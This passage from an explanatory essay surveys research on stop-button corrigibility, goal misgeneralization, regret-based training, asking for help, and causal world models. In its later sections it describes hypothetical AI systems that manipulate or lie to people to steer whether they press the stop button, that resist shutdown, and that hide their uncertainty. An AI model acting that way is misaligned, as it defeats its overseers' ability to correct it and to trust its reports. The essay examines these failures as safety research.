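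Even if regret were calculated exactly, a search for high regret could select the wrong situations if the reward were wrong. Suppose that in one situation out of 10,000, somebody dusts the stop button and the reward mistakenly counts this as a request to stop. A policy that sensibly keeps working would then appear to have high regret. Under random sampling, this situation would make up only 0.01 percent of training, but a search for high regret would select it repeatedly until the AI learned to stop whenever anyone dusted the button.

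Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing situations have a reliable reward, but acknowledge that this may not hold. Designers usually check a reward against ordinary cases and are less likely to have considered the strange ones that such a search finds. They suggest that future methods might treat the true goal as uncertain in rare situations and encourage caution there.

A correct reward can also leave regret a poor measure of danger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparisons with the best possible result don't separate a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. They compare performance with two other values:

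- The *baseline value*, V₀, is what would happen if nobody deployed the AI.
- The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, it might be the value of a world of randomly chosen blocks in place of a city that people had built.

For a number η between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ V₀ − η·(V₀ − V⊥)

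An η of 0 means only that the AI has done no better than doing nothing, while an η of 1 means it has undone everything that made the baseline better than a world unrelated to what people want.

Marklund and colleagues define these values as averages over the designer's uncertainty, but the same comparison is useful for single situations. Suppose an AI scores 0.60 in a situation where the best possible score is 1.00 and people would get 0.50 without it. In another situation, it scores 0.55 where the best is 0.95 and people would get 0.90 without it. Its regret is 0.40 in both, so a search for high regret ranks them equally, even though the AI helps people in the first and harms them in the second. If the orthogonal value in the second is 0.50, the AI has destroyed seven eighths of the difference between 0.90 and 0.50.

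This matters because training stops before every regret is close to zero. If training got that far, the AI would be close to the best result in both situations. A designer could lower the scores of harmful outcomes so that they produce larger regret, but that requires recognising those outcomes and deciding how much worse they are.

### Attempts with language models

The experiments with mice used small networks in simulated mazes. Language models seem well suited to the same approach, because a situation can be a piece of text and another model can write as many variations as the designer wants. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, describe a method of this kind called eva. It has two parts, a "creator" that produces prompts and a "solver" that learns to answer them:

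1. The solver writes several answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model scores them.
2. The method estimates the solver's regret from the scores. If training uses answers that the solver generates as it learns, the estimate is the best score minus the average. If training uses answers generated in advance, it is the best score minus the worst.
3. The creator selects prompts in proportion to these estimates and writes new variations on them.
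4. The solver trains on the resulting prompts, and the process starts again.

Ye and colleagues used Eva, which chooses training prompts by estimated regret, to train Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Eva raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 51.6 to 60.1 percent with one training algorithm and from 52.6 to 62.4 percent with another. Choosing prompts this way can therefore make a language model more useful, but these tests did not measure whether the model had learned the wrong goal.

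Eva's estimate has the same weakness as the record of best scores in Keys and Chests. If a model gives eight answers that all pursue the wrong goal and each scores 0.2, the estimated regret is 0, even if a better answer would have scored 0.9. The estimate then gives the creator no signal to write more prompts like that one. The method also assumes the reward model's scores are correct, so it would share the problem of the dusted button.

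Several papers from 2026 use related ideas to train language models, but for other purposes. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) selects problems according to how often the model has solved them. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) optimizes performance on the worst of several sources of training data. Its "regret" is an algorithm's shortfall from the best solution over the course of training, rather than a policy's shortfall in each situation. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), regret is part of a model of how people judge answers. No 2026 experiment that uses regret-based training to prevent goal misgeneralization in language models had been found by early October, and the evidence for that use still comes from gridworld experiments with simulated mice.

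### Situations that the search can't produce

The search needs some way to produce a distinguishing situation, however good the estimate and the reward are. When α was 0, all the programs in the main experiments failed because they never encountered one. PLR⊥ had none to replay, and ACCEL's edits couldn't create any.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried four versions of ACCEL with different edits. The version that could move the cheese anywhere, regardless of α, filled its store with distinguishing mazes and prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original generator never produced one. A designer can therefore make up for gaps in the training distribution without knowing which wrong goal the policy has learned. However, the designer still has to let the edits vary the relevant feature, in this case the position of the cheese. Changing only the walls would not have had the same effect,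 however many edits were made.

The examples don't have to cover every position. In another experiment, the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only within a small region around the corner, while the test mazes had it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly at every region size. The regret-based programs found and repeated the few useful mazes, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to follow the cheese across the whole maze.

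For a stop button, the equivalent of moving the cheese is changing what people want and how they try to get it. A designer can add people who reach for the button, as in counterfactual corrigibility, and the search can concentrate on the attempts that the AI handles worst. But the search can't find a person who shouts from the next room unless the simulator can produce one. Christiano similarly worried that nature, being much more complex than any training procedure, would expose kinds of failure that the adversary in adversarial training had missed.

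Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say designers may need a different approach if every situation available before use is non-distinguishing. They cite Trinh and colleagues (2024), who study systems that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

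## Asking for help or holding back in unfamiliar situations

A search can train a policy only on situations the simulator can produce, and a sample of real use contains only what has already happened. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley, Benjamin Plaut concludes that designers should expect training to miss some situations. He asks how a system can detect that it is in one and what it should do then.

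One reason to expect gaps is that the world keeps changing, so a system may meet a situation that wasn't possible during training. A deeper reason is that the training data may not determine the right action. Plaut imagines a coffee robot that always trained on a clear worktop and now finds a vase on it. Its training is equally consistent with it being good, bad or neutral to break the vase. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the data. A designer could add vases to the training, but the next unexpected object would create the same problem.

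Constant supervision would supply the information, but someone would have to check every action before it happened. A second AI could do the checking, but it might fail in the same unfamiliar situations. Plaut instead proposes that the system ask for help. If it needs help with one decision in 500, and an answer takes as long as a decision, one person could in principle support almost 500 systems. Until help arrives, the system does nothing or follows a safe fallback. The system asks before it acts, whereas under counterfactual oversight people judge a case afterwards.

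Gaps in training don't always cause failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* showed this for mice, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result in CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored coins elsewhere. When training placed the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was. But somebody had to know to vary the coin's position. Plaut accepts that systems sometimes generalize correctly, and denies only that they always can.

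### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Suppose an agent must choose between two irreversible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. An agent that learns only by trying things can only guess which to take. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some theory compares the agent only with what was still achievable after its mistakes, so an agent can count as successful even after losing all chance of reward.

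An agent that asks a mentor what to do doesn't have to guess, but having a mentor available isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find the safe action in another. With 10,000 sections and a million inputs, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

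The agent therefore needs the mentor's choices to follow a pattern that it can learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses this assumption to prove the agenda's main formal result. The agent acts for T steps without being reset, and a list of n numbers describes each state. It never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the agent's own total. If the agent makes a catastrophic mistake at the first step, the reward it loses at every later step therefore counts toward its regret.

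At each step the agent does the following:

1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent looks for a similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If there is none within a distance ε, it asks and copies the mentor.
3. Otherwise it follows the prediction. On a small random share of steps it also asks the mentor, so that the predictions keep improving.

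The proof depends on an assumption called *local generalization*. If the agent is in state s and takes the action the mentor would take in a nearby state s′, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most L times the distance between s and s′. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Under these conditions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret and the number of requests both grow no faster than

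T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The argument runs roughly as follows for one dimension and a million steps. The agent sets ε to 0.001 and asks the mentor at random about 32,000 times. Unfamiliar states add about 1,000 requests. The predictions are wrong about 32 times, and each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of an irreversible loss, because the mentor approved the same action in a state very close by. The total added risk is about 0.03. If such a loss deprives the agent of everything it could have earned in a million steps, the expected regret is about 32,000, or 10⁶ raised to the power ¾.

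Both quantities therefore shrink to nothing as a share of T, but the number of dimensions makes a large difference:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Requests as a share of a million steps | How many times longer T must be to halve that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 16 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 64 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 4.2 million |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on constantly asking for help when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that initial data would help considerably, because their agent starts with no knowledge. The result is best read as a proof that an agent can become self-sufficient without first making irreversible mistakes. It also guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, who may be mediocre.

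Plaut and Sarah Liaw have since proved a similar result without a mentor, which Plaut summarises in the agenda. At each step the agent either follows the policy it learned in training or abstains for a reward of 0. Within a certain distance of familiar situations, it tries the policy and stops using it wherever it does harm. Beyond that distance it always abstains, even where the policy would have worked. The longer the agent is due to operate, the larger the distance. The approach works only if harm grows gradually with unfamiliarity, so that mistakes close to familiar situations can't do too much harm. A vase that survives a touch but breaks under a slightly harder push would violate this assumption.

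### An experiment on when to ask

In both proofs, the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested an agent that has to estimate this. They trained it in CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. A second agent, trained on such levels, served as the expert and chose the first agent's next action whenever that agent asked for help.

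Trinh and colleagues tested five rules for when the agent should ask for help, based on how uncertain it was about its next action, and two versions of an anomaly detector. One version looked for unusual images, and the other looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal representation. All of these methods improved on never asking, but asking at random times clearly beat the five uncertainty rules and did about as well as the anomaly detector.

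The agent with the uncertainty rules mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. To find out how much better a rule for asking could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves, only to learn when to ask. Both did far better than all the other rules. The first policy received the game's images and asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the original agent's internal representation and asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, usually near ledges, where coins often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin at all, which may explain why the agent had asked so late. Running to the right had always been enough to earn the reward, so the agent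 had never needed to represent the coin.

In a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut also summarises, a request hands control to the expert for the rest of the level. The two best rules were to ask whenever the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and to ask with a fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The fixed probability works because a level lasts longer when the agent misses the coin. With a 1 percent chance per step, the agent has asked by step 50 in 39 percent of levels and by step 500 in 99 percent. Plaut points out this helps only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the request would usually come too late.

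CoinRun isn't an isolated case. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, where a system had to learn when to hand control to an expert it never met in training. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policies.

Results with language models are more encouraging. In a 2025 experiment that Plaut supervised, 12 models each carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Telling a model exactly when to quit a risky task raised its average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that it could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut concedes that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be safe.

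### Pessimism when there is only a fixed set of records

Sometimes a system has nobody to ask and can't safely experiment, so it has to learn from records of what people or earlier systems did. The usual cautious method is *pessimism*, which scores each action by a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest average score that the records still make plausible:

LCB(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a)

Here r̂(s, a) is the average recorded score of action a in situation s, and b(s, a) is a margin that shrinks as the number of records N grows. The system takes the action with the highest bound.

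Suppose a designer has records of 10,000 days, and someone reached for the stop button on 100 of them. On the other 9,900 days, the records are split evenly between two ways of working. With scores between 0 and 1, a margin of 1.6/√N is wide enough for all four recorded averages to be within their margins of the truth with 95 percent confidence. For the days with the button, this gives:

| Action | Records | Average score | Margin | Lower bound |
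|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Finish the job, then stop | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Lock the door to the button | 0 | unknown | unlimited | 0 |

A system that compared averages would finish the job first, based on four records, while the pessimistic system stops at once. The pessimistic system also avoids locking the door, although no record shows that locking it is bad.

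If every average is within its margin, the chosen action can fall short of any other action by at most twice that other action's margin. The records therefore have to cover the good action well but can leave out the bad ones.

The *coverage coefficient* measures how well the records cover a *target policy*, the good policy that the designer hopes to match. Let d(s, a) be how often the target policy meets situation s and takes action a there, and let μ(s, a) be the share of records with that situation and action. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

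C = max over s and a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A high C means poor coverage. If the target policy does something that never appears in the records, C is infinite. For one-step decisions with S situations, n records and m recorded averages, the learned policy's average shortfall from a target that takes one action in each situation is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(2·C·S·ln(2m/δ) / n)

If C is four times as large, the system needs four times as many records for the same guarantee. The bound also grows with the number of steps in the task.

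In the example, the target policy uses one of the two recorded ways of working on ordinary days and stops at once when someone reaches for the button. If ordinary days get 99 percent of the weight, as in the records, C is 2, and adding up the margins limits the average shortfall to about 0.05. A coverage objective that gives half its weight to days with the button raises C to 52 and the limit to about 0.19, even though the records and the target policy are the same. If the target policy instead finishes the job before stopping, C is 1,250, and the four records provide no guarantee on days with the button.

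### When holding back is the wrong response

Caution can conflict with a coverage objective. Designers adopt such an objective because they want the AI to act well in rare situations, where it has the least experience. If someone tries to stop the AI in an unfamiliar way and it responds cautiously by continuing what it was doing, it commits the failure the designers wanted to prevent.

The designer of a stop button can make shutting down the default, so that the AI stops when it doesn't understand what people are doing. This is reasonable if shutting down does no harm on average, a condition Carey and Everitt call caution. Stopping by default is less helpful for an AI driving on a motorway or following detailed instructions. Plaut accepts that some situations call for risky action, and would leave the decision to a supervisor. If no supervisor can answer in time, the system still has to use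 its fallback. Plaut also argues that people shouldn't deploy systems in high-stakes work if they can't at least partly supervise them.

Asking for help takes little human effort if unfamiliar situations are rare in real use, but they may be common for an AI that has trained mostly on imagined wishes. In training, the meetup AI never met people who reacted to its suggestions, so if it recognised this difference, it would have to ask almost all the time at first. Each answer would give it a real example, and it could eventually ask less often, but until then it would rely on the supervision that its training was meant to replace.

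A system that doesn't notice it is in an unfamiliar situation won't hold back, and this is the more serious difficulty. The agent in CoinRun had no internal sign that the coin had moved. Pessimism has the same weakness once a system has to group similar situations, because records of one situation then count as evidence about another. If the system ignores the feature that distinguishes them, its margins will be too small. A system with accurate causal knowledge might need fewer examples, but it would still have to notice that feature.

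Language models carry some usable information about their own uncertainty. In a study of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, Plaut and colleagues found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right, especially in more capable models. In models tuned for chat, though, that probability wasn't an accurate estimate of the chance of being right. Answering multiple-choice questions is also far simpler than deciding whether to continue a long task.

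A system might also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and hide this. Plaut grants that a misaligned system would probably misreport its uncertainty. He intends his approach as part of training, in which the designer leaves the system uncertain about its true objective so that it benefits from asking for help. The approach gives no protection if training has already produced a system that is confident of the wrong objective.

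Designers can test whether a system holds back when it should, but this also takes data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases a designer needs to certify that a system is right at least 90 percent of the time when it chooses to act. If the system's true error rate is 5 percent, the designer needs 179 cases in which it acted to have an 80 percent chance of certifying it. Certifying 50 kinds of situation separately takes 450 cases of each kind at that error rate, and 13,407 of each kind if the error rate is 9 percent. If one kind occurs once in 1,000 days, collecting even 450 cases from a single system would take more than 1,200 years.

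## Whether behaviour learned in altered situations carries over to the real one

Every way of training an AI relies to some extent on behaviour carrying over from training to use. Counterfactual corrigibility relies on it heavily, because training imposes a wish to stop the AI regardless of what the AI does, while real people's wish to stop it depends on its behaviour. Soares and tailcalled argued about how much this matters in the comments on *Stop button*, without reaching agreement.

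### What a capable learner would notice

Soares thought that designers could learn very little about real use from good behaviour in such training. He worried most about an AI whose goal depends on which wish an outside process has set. No outside process sets the wish in the real world, so the variable that decides the AI's goal doesn't exist there, and no training episode shows what the AI will do without it.

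Soares also expected a capable AI to notice during training that physics explains almost everything it sees, except that nothing it does changes whether people want to stop it. He argued that an intelligent learner would look for an explanation rather than dismiss this as a quirk, and that the correct explanation is that something has interfered with the people. tailcalled agreed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would give most of its probability to that explanation.

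In real use, the AI does something alarming, and people who have been calm for weeks rush to press the button. Soares pointed to a very general rule of thumb that if something stable changes sharply just after you act, you should consider that you caused it. An AI that follows this rule will suspect that it controls the hidden process it thinks controls people, and will then correctly believe that its behaviour decides which goal applies.

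This brings back the incentive to manipulate people. In the last version of the belief that Soares worked out, the AI scores B if people's wish to stop it ever becomes strong enough, and V otherwise. If it expects 1 from B and 0.9 from V, it gains by frightening people into wanting to stop it. If it expects 0.9 from B and 1 from V, it gains by keeping them calm, perhaps by lying to them. The incentive disappears only if the two expected scores are equal, and tailcalled's proposal was supposed to make that delicate balance unnecessary.

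A designer could try to prepare the AI by letting people react normally in training until a random moment and only then imposing the wish. Soares replied that the AI would then have an incentive to keep some people around as test subjects, to check whether their wishes still depended on its actions. It would resist shutdown until they no longer did, and since real people never stop reacting, it would keep resisting.

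### Exceptions and prompt stopping

tailcalled first replied that if every training episode breaks a general pattern in one particular case, a neural network learns that the pattern doesn't hold there. tailcalled imagined a "blocker", a connection that cancels the usual prediction about people whenever the prediction is that they will oppose the AI. Networks have plenty of room for such connections, and gradient descent doesn't reflect on whether an exception makes sense. tailcalled knew of no proof that capable learners must find anomalies troubling, and observed that most people seem content to live with them.

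The exception may be fragile, however. If a policy predicts people from fixed knowledge, the blocker would remain in place during use. A policy could also keep learning about people as it meets them, which would help it deal with unusual personalities. tailcalled admitted that Soares's argument is much stronger against a policy that keeps learning, and that even fixed knowledge might end up in some in-between state.

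The second reply was that an AI that stops promptly has little time to learn that people react to it. Suppose that after training the AI puts the odds at a million to one against its own acts provoking the wish. In training, the wish has a one in 1,000 chance of beginning in any minute. If people react to the AI, the wish is certain to begin in the minute after an alarming act. One such coincidence reduces the odds to 1,000 to one against, a second makes them even, and a third makes them 1,000 to one in favour of people reacting. An AI that is planning a meetup could see three coincidences in an afternoon, but an AI that shuts down after the first would not see another.

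This is a good reply for a stop button, but it holds only if the attempt to press the button is the AI's first evidence. People usually frown, complain and consult each other before they reach for a button, and each of these reactions would also be a coincidence if the AI's acts had no effect. An AI that keeps its memory across restarts would accumulate evidence from one shutdown to the next.

tailcalled conceded more than Soares did, withdrawing the claim that a situation is familiar if it is probable enough in training and admitting to having underestimated the whole argument. Soares allowed that a dull enough system would miss the anomaly, and offered a rock as an example. He also came to see some value in the belief itself, because an AI that assumes its acts can't affect people's wish to stop it has no reason to hide that its purposes conflict with theirs. He never accepted that training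 on altered people would produce that belief.

### What an AI must know to act well under interventions

Richens and Everitt prove a theorem, relevant to part of this dispute, about what an agent must have learned if it acts well under a wide range of interventions. In their setting, the agent makes one decision in an environment of several variables, and an observer knows how the agent's score depends on the decision and those variables. A *causal model* of the environment consists of a graph of which variables cause which, and the probability of each variable given its causes.

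Each intervention is *local*, meaning it changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as forcing the variable to a fixed value or swapping yes for no. An experimenter can also mix interventions by picking one at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies before it decides.

Suppose that the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments of this kind, its choices then determine an approximate causal model whose probabilities P′ satisfy

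|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable that influences the score, including variables that the agent never observes. The error γ(δ) is 0 when δ is 0, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are, since otherwise the agent could ignore them. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the score but never its average, because no decision would depend on it.

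The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with two yes-or-no variables, and the earlier example of faults and button presses shows how it goes. Each day, the AI must either save its work or carry on, before it knows whether anyone will press the button. Saving scores 1 if somebody presses it and 0 if nobody does, and carrying on scores the reverse. An observer wants to learn p, the chance of a press on a day when an experimenter forces a fault:

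1. The experimenter forces a fault. The AI saves its work, which shows only that p is at least one half.
2. The experimenter forces a fault and also holds the button up. The AI carries on.
3. The experimenter mixes the two, forcing only the fault with probability q and also holding the button up with probability 1 − q.
4. The observer looks for the value of q at which the AI switches from carrying on to saving.

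Under the mixture, the average score is qp for saving and 1 − qp for carrying on. These are equal when q = 1/(2p), so the observer can calculate p from the switching point. The observer can do the same for days without a fault by mixing in days on which the experimenter holds the button down.

| The experimenter forces | And mixes in | Value of q at the switch | Chance of a press that this reveals |
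|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | A fault with the button held up | 0.556 | 0.90 |
| No fault | No fault with the button held down | 0.505 | 0.01 |

Forcing a fault raises the chance of a press from 1 to 90 percent, so faults cause presses. In Richens and Everitt's version, the score depends on both variables, so the observer can use the same procedure to test whether presses cause faults. They don't if the chance of a fault is the same whether the experimenter forces the button down or up.

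The same example shows why the error grows with regret. If the AI tolerates a regret of 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.528 and q = 0.583, so the observer can tell only that p is between about 0.86 and 0.95. Weak causes become undetectable first. At that level of regret, the observer couldn't tell from the AI's choices whether something raises the chance of a press from 1 to 3 percent.

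Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, so knowing the causal model is roughly equivalent to being able to act well under interventions. A causal model that has an error of at most a small ε and leaves out no common causes is enough to find policies whose regret under interventions grows in proportion to ε. This holds for any score that depends on the variables in the model, not just the one the agent trained on.

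A simulation tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden yes-or-no variables. The procedure reconstructed the causal graph and the probabilities from the choices of agents with bounded regret. The simulation measured how the errors varied with the regret bound and compared them with those from random guessing. The results support the procedure, but the simulation didn't test whether ordinary training produces agents with such low regret.

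### Agents whose acts change their surroundings

The theorem applies only if the agent's decision doesn't affect any environment variable that feeds into its score, though the decision may affect the score directly. Sorting images satisfies this condition, because the label an AI chooses doesn't change the picture. An AI that frightens people into reaching for a button violates it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that the agent in the theorem has no chain of consequences to reason through, and Soares's argument is about such a chain.

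Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this condition, because it mainly simplifies the proofs. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even if their actions affect it. Their example is a robot that moves around an industrial plant, uses tools and transforms products. They also give an algorithm that extracts causal knowledge from such agents' choices. The main conclusion therefore holds in settings much closer to the stop button.

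Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different route. They keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals, which can consist of up to n sub-goals in a row. The agent fully observes the environment and can get from any state to any other. If its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its choices determine every transition probability P in the environment with an error of at most

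√(2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)))

The observer estimates these probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the observer can estimate a probability of one half to within about 0.11. With n = 1,000, the error falls to about 0.02. Even if the agent achieves its goals only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would, the observer can still estimate the probability to within 0.07 at n = 1,000.

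For a rare event, the permitted error can exceed the event's probability. At n = 50 and δ = 0.1, it is about 2 percentage points for an event with a probability of 1 percent, so an agent could be highly competent without having learned that the event can happen. A person reaching for a stop button may well be such an event, which is one reason to force it in training. An agent that cares only about the next state can even act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

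Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents because they failed completely at some goals, but the probabilities recovered from them still had a low average error. The agents had evidently learned more about the environment than the worst-case bound required.

They also show that adapting to altered environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can plan perfectly from their joint probabilities, and it needs to know which one causes the other only when somebody intervenes on one of them. An AI trained on a wide range of tasks in the ordinary world may therefore still be unprepared for a world in which a designer has altered people's wishes, or for the change back to their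 original wishes.

None of this settles whether an AI would notice that change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that in all three results the agent receives its task or its altered environment as a known input. Nobody will tell a deployed AI that people have begun to react to it, so it has to infer this from what happens. Richens and Everitt answer that a known change is easier to handle than an unknown one, so an agent facing an unknown change needs all the knowledge that a known one would require. Their argument is right, but it only establishes what the agent must know, not whether it would detect the change.

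### What the theorems lend to each side

The theorems support Soares's view that an AI could not act well in a very broad range of altered situations without understanding how people work. If an objective covered people whose wishes arise in many different ways, including in response to the AI, the AI would have to know how those wishes arise to meet it.

But B_s + V_f isn't broad in this respect. The designer always sets people's wish to stop the AI by intervention, so the AI can get a perfect score whatever it believes about how that wish depends on what people have seen it do. Training therefore gives the AI no reason to learn that the wish responds to its behaviour, which fits tailcalled's account of the blocker. Training also gives it no reason to behave well if it learns this another way, perhaps from other data about people, and the theorems don't support tailcalled on that point.

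The theorems show that low regret under all of these interventions requires causal knowledge, but it doesn't follow that training on some interventions produces low regret under others. Richens and Everitt warn that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data fail to determine, however strong its incentive. Suppose people in the data look frightened exactly when they want to stop the AI. The data then don't show whether the fright causes the wish or the reverse, and an AI that guesses wrong will mispredict what happens when it frightens somebody. The designer could supply the missing evidence with episodes in which the AI's own behaviour provokes the wish, but tailcalled refused to include those episodes.

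A good causal model lets an agent find a good policy for any objective, so the knowledge that would help an AI respect people's wishes would also help it work out how to change those wishes.

### Training that selects among ready-made policies

Two policies can get the same reward in training and behave differently elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models containing several such policies and observed which ones remained after training.

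In their simplest experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues put one of two labels, A or B, in front of each of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. A policy called Alice answers correctly after label A and refuses after label B, while a policy called Bob does the opposite. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 example answers, half from each policy. Each answer began with the policy's name to show which policy the model was following. After this training, the model chose each name about half the time.

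They then trained the model by reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. After training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions with label A and fell from 40 percent to zero on questions with label B. The questions were the same under both labels and the original model had scored about 65 percent, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead produced the reverse result.

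A short piece of mathematics explains why. Suppose the model follows policy i with probability wᵢ and that policy earns an average reward of rᵢ in training. If training can change only the probabilities, it maximizes

w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under gradient ascent the probability of every policy with less than the highest reward falls towards zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with the higher probability increases its lead. A policy's behaviour outside training has no effect on its reward rᵢ, so it can't affect the outcome.

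The effect also appeared with more policies. A second experiment used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under a different set of three labels and refused under the other three. After reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F, the model settled on the one policy that answered under all three. Its accuracy rose to roughly 60 percent under those labels and dropped to zero under the others.

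A third experiment is relevant to retraining a system regularly on recent cases. The labels were years, and each of three policies answered questions up to a different cutoff year and refused later ones. The first stage of training strongly favoured the policy with the earliest cutoff.

| After training on | Most common policy | How often the model followed it | Accuracy on questions from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
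| Examples of all three policies | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0 |
| Questions from 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0 |
| Questions from 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0 |

Each update corrected the policy's behaviour for the year it covered but not for the following year. This result depends on the delay between training and use. Under counterfactual oversight, a random draw can select a case from the current year as soon as it arises, so a policy that refuses this year's questions would start losing reward immediately.

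The experiments prove that such failures are possible, but they provide little evidence about how often they happen. Barzdukas and colleagues installed every policy themselves, and no policy in the third experiment answered questions from 2027, so training could not select one that did. The first experiment also had no policy that answered under both labels. Such a policy would have tied with Alice, and the starting probabilities would have influenced which of them prevailed. The pattern held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the two labels. It was less clear when the policies differed in the language they reasoned in rather than in name. Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to make the setting realistic in all these ways at once, and they don't claim that natural failures have the same mechanism.

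The results partly support each side of the dispute over the stop button. A small network learned to treat identical questions in opposite ways because of a single label, which makes tailcalled's blocker more plausible, although the examples here explicitly demonstrated both kinds of behaviour. But the reward in training couldn't preserve behaviour in other situations. If the designer randomly imposes people's wish for the system to stop, a policy that stops whenever people want it to earns almost the same reward as one that stops unless its own conduct provoked the wish. Which policy survives may then depend on which was more common in the network beforehand, and neither Soares nor tailcalled had any way to know that.

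### An experiment that would separate the two views

An experiment on this question should have agents learn their policies through training rather than install the policies in advance. Experimenters could train agents in a simulated world where people react normally to everything the agent does, except that a random draw, independent of the agent's behaviour, decides whether they want to stop it. They would then remove the draw and test the agents in a world where their behaviour affects whether people want to stop them. A comparison group of agents would take the same test with the draw still in place, so that ordinary mistakes wouldn't be counted as a failure to carry over.

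Experimenters need to measure whether an agent still lets people stop it just after it has provoked them, and whether it begins to influence their wish to stop it. They could detect this influence by making stopping worth more to the agent than working in some runs and less in others. An agent that has concluded that it controls the wish should provoke people when stopping is worth more and soothe them when it is worth less. An agent that has kept the exception it learned in training should do neither.

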